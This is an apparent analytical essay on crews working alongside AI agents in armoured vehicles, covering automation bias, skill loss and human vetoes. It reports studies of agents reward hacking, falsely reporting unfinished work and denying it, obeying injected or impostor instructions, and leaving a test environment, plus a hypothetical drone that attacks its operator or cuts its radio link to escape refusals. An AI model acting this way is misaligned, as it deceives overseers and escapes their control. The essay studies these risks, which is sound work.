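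In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in a tournament in teams alongside AI agents. For some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents and settled on a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a right answer in 1.7%. But when one agent happened to repeat the team's own mistake, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. A gunner with two agents might likewise dismiss the one that is right because the other agrees with the gunner.

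When the same players had to decide whether an agent could answer without asking them, they more often made the opposite error and relied on it too much. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of a game, and Gor and colleagues compared the timing with a perfect strategy that nobody could have known in advance. Teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases, by which time it might already have lost them points. They muted one too early in only 18% of cases, but these errors lasted longer, at almost ten questions on average in a game of 20.

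One plausible explanation is that people defend an answer they have already given, but have no answer of their own to defend when they let an agent act alone. If so, a gunner who identifies targets before seeing the agent's opinion will tend to ignore that opinion too often, while a gunner who watches the agent identify targets will tend to trust it too much.

Experience can also lead people to rely on automation too little. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which newcomers to an automated aid tended to trust it. After working with it, they used it too little, even when it performed better than they did. The problem disappeared when participants received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, but crews in combat seldom get such feedback.

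A crew that accepts all of its agent's advice gradually stops making its own decisions. Ignoring good advice avoids this, but it wastes the agent and may kill the crew.

### Losing the skill

People who leave a task to a machine practise it less, but some of their skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off. Only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, and none practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

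The pilots had retained their manual flying skills better than the thinking skills needed to fly. Without the autopilot or flight director, they left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments while approaching the airport area, although they were somewhat less exact about speed and altitude. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

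Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and made some of the instruments fail. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Most of the pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

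Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by actively following the automation, and lose them if they think about something else. This is sensible, but the correlations do not establish it, since inattentive pilots may be worse at navigation anyway.

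The experiment also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it shows what they could not do but only suggests that they had lost the ability. A 1971 study that Casner and colleagues discuss makes such a loss more likely. It found that pilots who had not flown for four months had kept most of their control skills but had forgotten a good deal about procedures.

Doctors are a closer comparison for the gunner, since both search moving images for small, important details. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where 19 experienced doctors began using such an AI for some examinations. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced,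 and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

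| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it arrived. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but they showed no lasting gain once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, so they apparently learned little from it.

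The trial is reassuring, but it does not overturn the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the findings may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might fade once people work unaided again.

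That would be good news for a hospital that can withdraw the AI and wait. But a crew's agent is most likely to fail while the crew is using it every day, which is the situation the Polish doctors were in.

This evidence comes from doctors and airline pilots rather than soldiers, and both groups kept doing much of the job themselves. The doctors still handled the camera and looked at every image. The commander and gunner of the armoured vehicle may not drive at all for a year, so they could lose more skill than the doctors did. They would probably remember how to steer, but the evidence from pilots suggests they would be more likely to struggle with choosing a route, judging the ground and working out what had gone wrong.

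### Removing the people and equipment

A crew can keep all its skills and still depend on an agent because there are no longer enough people to do the work. Frizell and Weir (2024) discuss this problem on future warships in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. Navies want smaller crews partly so that fewer sailors are in danger when a ship is attacked.

Suppose two sailors each run one of a ship's systems. The navy automates both systems and keeps one sailor to watch them. This works well until a missile strike disables the automation. The remaining sailor must then do both jobs, in a situation too complex for the automation, and may not have practised either recently. Frizell and Weir add that the work may be only a secondary duty for that sailor. They doubt that a reduced crew could do much with the backup manual controls. A second automatic system could take over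 from the first, but if it also failed, the sailor would have to step in even later, after more damage.

If the agents failed in the US Army's planned platoon, and each of its six uncrewed vehicles needed one soldier to drive it remotely, about half the platoon would be occupied with driving. The armoured vehicle has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a gunner who took over the driving would leave nobody to operate the gun, and a commander who did so would have no time to command. This is an argument rather than data, but the basic arithmetic is hard to dispute.

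Equipment and procedures can disappear too. Designers may leave out the driver's seat to save weight, and an army that no longer needs drivers may close the school that trained them. Such decisions are hard to reverse. People outside the crew make them, so the crew cannot avoid this kind of dependence by being more alert.

Dependence is sometimes reasonable. Navies already accept that a warship's crew cannot move the ship without its engines. Frizell and Weir grant that a navy might rely on a system its crew cannot replace if failures are very rare and the benefits are large, or if the ship can carry on without the system. The danger is that a navy counts on its sailors as a backup after removing the conditions that would let them serve as one.

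### Air France 447

Airliners keep their pilots as a backup, and the loss of Air France Flight 447 shows how hard that role can be. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and made the readings unreliable. The captain had just gone to rest, so when the autopilot disconnected, as designed, the two co-pilots had to fly by hand without him.

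One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and at one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the pilots never recognised the stall, and mostly kept the nose up when they needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

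*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of skill loss through automation. It quotes the French accident report, which listed the absence of any training in hand-flying at high altitude as one of the contributing causes. But this describes a skill the pilots had never properly learned, rather than one they had lost. An aircraft handles differently in the thin air at cruising altitude, so hand-flying near airports would not have fully prepared them. The distinction will matter more as people begin their careers alongside capable agents, because refresher training cannot restore a skill they never learned.

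The crew had other problems besides a lack of practice. The fault that disconnected the autopilot also took away the airspeed readings they needed to fly without it, and switched the flight controls to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. The stall warning was misleading because it stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilots correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had kept control after the same fault on similar aircraft, so dependence on automation cannot be the whole explanation.

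The airline industry responded partly by calling for more practice. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, now recommends that pilots regularly fly manually. It warns that continuous use of automation could reduce their ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

A military agent could fail in a similar way. If dust or jamming blinds its sensors, the crew may lose the agent and their own view of the battlefield at once. Unlike an airliner, an armoured vehicle can stop while the crew works out what has happened, but in an ambush stopping could be the most dangerous thing to do.

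## What if the agent does something its crew did not intend?

When dust shuts an agent down, the crew at least knows that something is wrong. An agent can also keep working and do something that nobody in the crew wanted. Its objective may leave out something the commander cared about, or the situation may be unlike its training data. An enemy may have interfered with it. It may also get around a rule, or report work that it has not done. (An agent might also depart from an order that is itself unlawful or mistaken, but whether to permit that is a question of authority.)

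### An objective with something missing

Designers often train an agent by scoring what it does and reinforcing whatever scores well. Suppose they score the agent that drives the armoured vehicle on how quickly it arrives and how little it exposes the vehicle to enemy fire. The commander tells it to wait somewhere safe, and it parks behind an occupied school because the building hides the vehicle. The commander would have ruled this out, but the score did not depend on who was in the building.

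Software agents already make this kind of mistake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The best-known military example never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, which Willison (2023) reproduces, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals were stopping it from doing so. DroneXL (2023) quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat."

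The story spread widely online. On 2 June the society added a correction, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted misspeaking and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. TWZ reports that Hamilton also said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible: "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

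The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, but it illustrates how hard it is to design a good scoring rule. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. If the operator refuses permission for three, a drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that ignores the operator earns 100. The designers could deduct 50 points for every site destroyed after a refusal, which would cut the disobedient drone's score to −50. But a drone that never received the refusals would still earn 100, so training could favour one that interrupts its own radio link. Awarding points only for approved sites would remove that incentive, but it would also reward the drone for making every site look like a good target.

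A drone can learn by trial and error to attack its operator or a radio mast only if it can try doing so in training. It cannot try this in a simulator that contains only missile sites and terrain. The risk is greater with an agent that can work out a plan it has never practised.

More capable agents should make simple omissions rarer, because they are better at inferring what a commander would want. They are also better at finding high-scoring plans that the designers never considered. Flaws in these plans may be harder to notice, since the plans can look sensible to a crew that doesn't know what the agent has traded away.

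### A situation unlike the training data

An agent can also do well in training for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives two examples from earlier research. A game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

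The gunner's agent could go wrong in the same way. If its training pictures mostly showed friendly vehicles on paved bases and enemy vehicles in open country, it might learn to tell tarmac from grass. It would score well on similar pictures but label a friendly vehicle in a field as an enemy.

More capable models do not seem to have become much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research questions that required tools such as a web browser, and on 26 airline customer-service requests. It ran every task five times. It also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the tools fail at random 20% of the time.

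One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that gets across a certain kind of stream in four attempts out of five (*p* = 0.8) scores only 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. The scores make sense because a crew can plan around an agent that never crosses streams, but one that usually succeeds is more likely to leave them stuck in the water.

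The newer models were far more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. Most models handled failing tools well. Many did worse when the same instruction was reworded, and a commander under fire may not phrase an order as the designers expected.

The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence gives the gunner no clue which labels to check, even though its confidence is accurate on average. On the research questions, the newer models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

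Unfamiliar situations will probably cause fewer failures as agents become more capable, since an agent that has learned from more varied data encounters fewer situations that are new to it. But its crew will have less practice at spotting the failures that remain, and the agent may not express any doubt when it fails.

### Interference by an enemy

In combat, the enemy is looking for the agent's weaknesses. They might set up decoys, send false navigation signals or, if the agent reads text, leave misleading instructions where it will find them. For example, an enemy with a captured radio could send the driver agent a message telling it to wait at a crossroads. According to Full Fact, Hamilton warned in his 2023 talk that AI is easy to trick.

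In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and broad control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. In the eleven main cases, some agents disclosed private information or obeyed people who had no authority over them. One stored a set of rules that an outsider could edit, then sent another agent the link to those rules without being asked. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently, which would be dangerous on a battlefield.

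Shapira and colleagues think that better engineering could fix some of these failures but that others are more fundamental. A language model receives its orders and its data as one stream of text, so it has no reliable way to tell a real order from a message that looks like one. An army can require encrypted radios that verify the sender, which would stop the impostor at the crossroads but not a misleading sign the agent reads through its own camera.

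The agents also resisted some attacks, for instance by refusing to help forge emails, but their reasons were not always sound. Two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent message by trusting the account that the attacker claimed to have taken over. The researchers set out to provoke failures, so the study shows that failures can happen but not how often. The agents also had more freedom to act than their competence warranted, which a careful army could avoid.

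Larger competitions give a better idea of how often attacks work. In a public challenge run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In a similar contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

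At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 231 attempts, if every attempt had the same independent chance. An enemy might not get that many chances against a moving vehicle, but one that had captured a copy of the agent could practice on it as often as it liked. A more capable agent should be harder to fool with crude tricks, so the tricks that still work would be subtle ones, which a crew is also less likely to notice.

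### Wrong advice to a whole team

Having several people check the agent may not protect a crew, because they may all make the same mistake. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested this with 17 people in virtual reality. Each person saw the view from a drone flying over a landscape and had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A marker over the object showed how the AI had classified it, red for a target and blue for anything else. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong.

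The participants never worked together. Baker and colleagues instead combined their answers afterwards to simulate teams of up to eight. They also recorded brain activity, and trained a program to estimate from the signals before each response how likely that person was to be right. In low light, when the AI's cue was correct, a majority vote of eight people was right 99.0% of the time. The results were very different when the cue was wrong:

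| Simulated team of eight, low light, wrong AI cue | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by each person's stated confidence | 54.4% |
| Votes weighted by brain signals | 68.3% |
| Best individual in the team | 82.6% |

A larger team normally does better because its members make different mistakes, which cancel out. Here the same wrong cue misled most members, so the majority vote of eight did slightly worse than teams of two (46.5%) and worse than tossing a coin. Weighting the votes by brain signals prevented the worst of this, but the weighted vote still did much worse than the best individual, although a real team would not know in advance who that was.

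The published averages imply that about one cue in six was wrong. Across the low-light trials, the team's majority vote was right 89% of the time, slightly better than following the AI every time. The advice therefore did not ruin the team's overall performance, but the team's errors were concentrated in the trials where the AI was wrong. An enemy who could choose when the AI gave wrong cues would do much more damage.

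The study had few participants, who didn't fly the drone and couldn't discuss what they saw. In a real vehicle, a commander who spotted friendly markings could tell the gunner. The researchers made some of the AI's cues wrong themselves, so the AI was not trying to deceive anyone, despite the paper's title. Given these limits, the result is best read as a warning that a second person adds little protection if both people rely on the same screen.

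### Broken rules and false reports

Suppose the commander orders the agent to check three culverts for bombs, using a small robot, and to reach a bridge by noon. The agent checks two, records all three as clear, and arrives on time. Its objective included the third culvert, and no enemy interfered. Falsely reporting the third check made the task appear complete on the commander's screen sooner than doing the check would have.

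AI researchers call this reward hacking, or simply cheating. The word describes what an agent does and need not imply an intention to deceive. In December 2026, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. Faisal reports the range:

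| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. That is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but it cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. Cheating is a separate problem from enemy interference. Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

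The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where models are allowed to attack some systems but not others. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models cheated neither more nor less often, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than capability. But it expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage.

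Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, though this may have been a mistake. Either way, the crew approaches the bridge with the third culvert unchecked.

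Independent records are more useful. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived someone, and five in which it acted in ways that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is reassuring for an office, but less so for a crew in the field. A crew that finds out about the missing check from the logs back at base has oversight of the agent, but the crew did not have control when it drove over the culvert.

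Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the US Army's planned platoon had six vehicles whose agents shared solutions, correcting one agent might not stop the other five from cheating.

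### From software to vehicles and weapons

Nearly all of this evidence about agents comes from software tasks, so it applies most directly to crews that use the same general-purpose models for planning, messages and records. Recording an unchecked culvert as "clear" is also a software task, even though the culvert may contain a bomb.

The percentages do not apply to an agent that drives or aims, which usually has fewer possible actions and may have no access to the system that scores it. But its mistakes are harder to undo than a deleted file, which a team can often restore from a backup. Success is also harder to verify in combat, where a crew may never learn who was in a building it fired on. AISI names military decision-making as an area where unintended actions could be very harmful.

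In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that minor cheating is a warning of misbehavior in more serious settings. Some evidence supports this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI agents left a closed test environment and attacked another company's systems (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). But those were general-purpose models, and nobody has shown that an agent trained only to fly dogfights would develop such habits. It is not publicly known how often military agents break their rules.

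### The case that these are reliability problems

Many aerospace engineers would find it misleading to say that an agent cheats. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe an autonomous system as one to which a human gives "delegated and bounded authority". They warn that treating AI as if it could have human qualities such as ethics creates unrealistic expectations. They treat safety as an engineering problem in which designers must specify what the system should do, make it work reliably across many conditions, and be able to check how it behaves.

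They also offer a practical remedy called run-time assurance. A simple program that engineers fully understand monitors a complex agent's commands and changes any that would break a safety limit. For the armoured vehicle, the program could continually calculate the stopping distance and brake before the vehicle entered a forbidden zone. This would work whether the agent was heading there because of a bad objective, an unfamiliar road or a false signal, provided that the program had its own trustworthy source of position data. Auto GCAS works the same way, but it monitors a human pilot.

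The argument for narrow agents is strong, because an agent that can only steer, accelerate and brake cannot falsify a report or persuade another agent to do so. But a limiter enforces only the rules that somebody has been able to write down. Engineers can define a minimum altitude precisely, whereas "don't hide behind civilians" requires the limiter to recognise civilians, which is as hard as the agent's own task. The argument also weakens as armed forces give agents the ability to use language, wider access and vaguer orders.

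The reliability studies cannot settle the matter. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks and misaligned goals, and they note that an agent can be perfectly consistent while pursuing the wrong goal. They also draw a comparison with aviation, where US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A test of a few hundred software tasks could not demonstrate anything close to that level of reliability.

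A better test would check whether an agent breaks rules more often when doing so helps it. Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated missions with a forbidden zone on the map. Crossing the zone saves ten minutes in 500 of them and no time in the rest. If the agent enters the zone five times in each group, it probably has a navigation problem, and better sensors or maps should help. If it enters 30 times when that saves time and only twice when it doesn't, it is probably breaking the rule to save time, and better sensors might only help it find the shortcut.

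Testers would also need to compare the agent's reports with independent recordings, and to include test missions that the agent could not easily tell from real ones. Until armed forces publish such results, it seems reasonable to treat a narrow flying or driving agent mainly as a reliability problem, but not to assume the same of a general-purpose model in the same vehicle.

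## Should a human keep the final say when the agent is usually right?

The usual response to fears about military AI is to require a person to approve any use of lethal force. This rule is easy to defend while the agent makes many mistakes. It is harder to defend once the agent is right more often than the person checking it, because some vetoes will then replace a right choice with a wrong one.

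### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines. A centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, representing a team in which the human does the thinking and the machine supplies the speed and strength. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many future teams, people will carry out what a machine has decided. These are minotaur teams, named after the creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

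Their main reason is that AI has improved faster at mental work than robots have at physical work. Software can already combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to find targets, but armies still need people to load guns, clear buildings and repair engines. In Amazon's warehouses, software likewise decides where to store each product and tells workers where to walk, and the workers could not find the goods without it.

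Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that aircraft are an exception, because flying involves little handling of objects. The armoured vehicle, whose agent does the driving, would not be an exception if the agent also chose the route and ranked the targets. The commander and gunner would then mostly be there to load the gun and repair the tracks.

Competition could also push armies to hand control to machines. If a computer allocates targets faster than a person can, the side that lets it do so will tend to win and to lose fewer soldiers. Sparrow and Henschke therefore think commanders may sometimes have a moral duty to put their troops under a machine's direction.

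They also find the idea troubling because a machine cannot respect the people it sends into danger or take part in the reason-giving that separates legitimate authority from domination. But they concede that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths, often without explaining why. It is therefore hard to say exactly why it is worse when a machine does it, though one practical difference is that a court can try a general.

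In a podcast debate, the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), Scharre replied to Sparrow that societies choose how to use a technology, and that there may be tasks only people should do even if machines do them better. Scharre also observed that armed forces were adopting AI slowly, with only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget going to it. That observation was less reassuring by May 2026, when the Pentagon was requesting almost $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026).

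The history of chess doesn't fully support either side. For a time, a person paired with a program could beat any person or program playing alone. Programs then improved so much that, in Scharre's words, "the human just gets in the way." The human partner left the game rather than becoming subordinate to the program. War is much less orderly than chess, however, and an opponent can do many things that no rulebook covers.

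A team can be both a centaur, in which a human directs a machine, and a minotaur, in which a machine directs humans. This happens when a human officer gives a goal to an agent that then directs a squad. Keeping a human "in charge" may therefore mean little to the soldiers in the vehicle, because they still take their orders from the agent.

### How authority drifts

An agent can gain authority without anyone granting it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, tells a story about his mother buying a paperback. The cashier scanned it and announced a price of over a thousand dollars. When she objected that this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the screen.

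Hawkins lists five sources of authority in organisations: formal position, expertise, personal relationships, influence over others and control of rewards. An agent's authority comes mostly from expertise. People give an agent a task because it knows something they don't or can do something they can't, so the person working beside it is seldom qualified to check its output. Hawkins suspects that inexperienced leaders will defer to agents more than veterans will.

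William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College call this process "minotaur drift" in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. An officer on a division's staff told one of them that it is easier "to edit than create" when people or experience are short. A staff that edits the agent's plans every day gets little practice at making its own. Their most serious example is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza. They write that its designers intended deliberate human oversight, but that people under the pressure of combat used it to avoid making the decisions themselves. They do not measure how often officers rejected a target, so the example illustrates their claim but does not test it.

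Barry and Wilcox argue that people should keep command because generative AI cannot exercise judgement in unprecedented situations. It would be unwise to rest the case for human command on that claim. Scharre pointed out in 2023 that programs had invented opening moves in chess and Go that experts did not fully understand, and AI has become far more capable since.

Control can also drift to the agent before the human sees a decision. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes operators who choose among options that a machine has already selected. Suppose the agent finds eleven vehicles, shows the gunner three, and parks where the gun can reach only those three. The gunner can refuse all three but cannot choose any of the other eight.

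Elise Annett and James Giordano argue in Breaking Defense that a veto over the final strike comes too late. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights on everything the agent does. Aims and rules of engagement would stay fixed, while the agent's freedom to react quickly would vary with the situation. The proposal is sensible but limited, because the software can only include intentions that somebody thought to write down.

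If authority follows expertise, giving the agent a low formal rank might be a simple remedy. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) tested the effect of rank on 31 people recruited through Facebook. The participants guided simulated aircraft past a danger zone in 24 short rounds, with recommendations from an agent. Every participant held a rank of two stars, while the agent wore one, two or three stars and looked like either a man or a machine. All the agents had false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%.

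Gall and Stanton found that the odds of participants accepting a recommendation were about one and a half times as high for a one-star agent as for a higher-ranking three-star one. They had expected people to follow a human-like agent more when it outranked them. Participants also blamed the human-like agent more when it had three stars than when it had one, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and by 0.92 points in hard rounds. Rank made no significant difference to how much they blamed the machine-like agents.

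These results are weak evidence about rank. Gall and Stanton urge caution because participants gave all six agents nearly the same score when asked whether each was a leader or a follower, so the stars may not have made anyone feel outranked. Participants accepted only 1,688 of 8,195 recommendations (21%), but the count includes ignored recommendations as rejections, so someone who was merely busy would appear distrustful. The experiment also did not test the kind of drift Hawkins describes, because none of the agents knew more than the others. If the finding holds up, a low rank would make people follow the agent more, when an army worried about drift would want them to follow it less.

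### When a veto helps

Whether a veto reduces harm depends on how well the human uses it. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the human catches, and *f* the share of its correct choices that the human wrongly overrides. Let *C*1 be the cost of an uncaught error and *C*2 the cost of a wrongful override. The veto helps if

*e* × *h* × *C*1 > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C*2

The left side is the average harm that the veto prevents per decision, and the right side is the average harm that it causes.

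Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. The gunner catches and corrects half of the 20 errors, but can also wrongly override any of the 980 correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the veto does more harm than good once the gunner wrongly overrides more than ten correct decisions, or about 1%. If an uncaught error is ten times as harmful as a wrongful override, the limit rises to about 10%.

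| Agent's error rate (*e*) | Errors the human catches (*h*) | Limit on *f*, equal costs | Limit on *f*, uncaught error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 56% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last row accounts for complacency. As the agent improves, the limit tightens both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the human monitor will probably catch a smaller share of them.

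If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and blocking a right choice does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, the gunner's veto does more harm than good unless the gunner is at least 49 times as likely to object to a wrong choice as to a right one. Being more cautious does not help much, because a gunner who objects more readily will stop more correct choices along with more errors. Someone who cannot tell the two apart adds nothing, however conscientious they are. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people.

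The harm from each kind of mistake depends on the decision. If the agent wants to fire at a distant vehicle that hasn't noticed the crew, an uncaught error could kill civilians, while a wrongful veto loses a target the crew may well find again. If the agent wants to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a wrongful veto could kill the crew. If that made a wrongful veto ten times as harmful as an uncaught error, *f* would have to stay below about 0.1% in the example above. The same crew could therefore reasonably have a veto over the gun but not over the interceptor.

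The condition leaves out the time checking takes. A crew in combat cannot measure any of these quantities, but instructors can estimate *h* and *f* in training, where they know which targets were real. Without these estimates, an army that insists on a veto does not know whether the veto helps.

### Responsibility

Many people would want a human to decide even if the veto failed this test, because somebody must answer for the result. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. Logs that explained why the agent labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier would provide traceability but not accountability.

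The last person involved in a decision is not necessarily the one who should answer for it. A gunner who had three seconds and no reason to doubt the agent's label had little real choice. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible, which seems fairer if that person chose to use the agent and set its limits.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, builds on this idea to argue that a weapon can be permissible even if nobody can supervise or recall it after launch. Wood imagines one that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also program it to shut down after an hour. The weapon then picks its own targets,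 but the commander has decided what kind of thing it will attack, where and when.

In Wood's comparison, a soldier who throws a grenade controls the throw but not the path of each fragment. If the grenade kills a civilian the soldier could not see, we may ask whether the soldier took enough care, but we do not conclude that nobody was in control.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision a person has already made. A "will-offloading" system makes the decision for the person. Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets. Wood argues that an analyst who approves hundreds of its suggestions because the computer has seen more data is no longer making meaningful moral choices and has become a minotaur. An officer with a veto over every strike may therefore exercise less judgement than one who launches a weapon that nobody can stop.

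That comparison is convincing, and it counts against treating the final say as proof of control. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly describes people as handlers, who are responsible for using independent systems with judgement and care. But Wood's argument assumes that the armed force acts in good faith, that users understand the weapon's weaknesses and that the weapon does not learn in the field. Wood also says that the argument is not a positive case for using such weapons.

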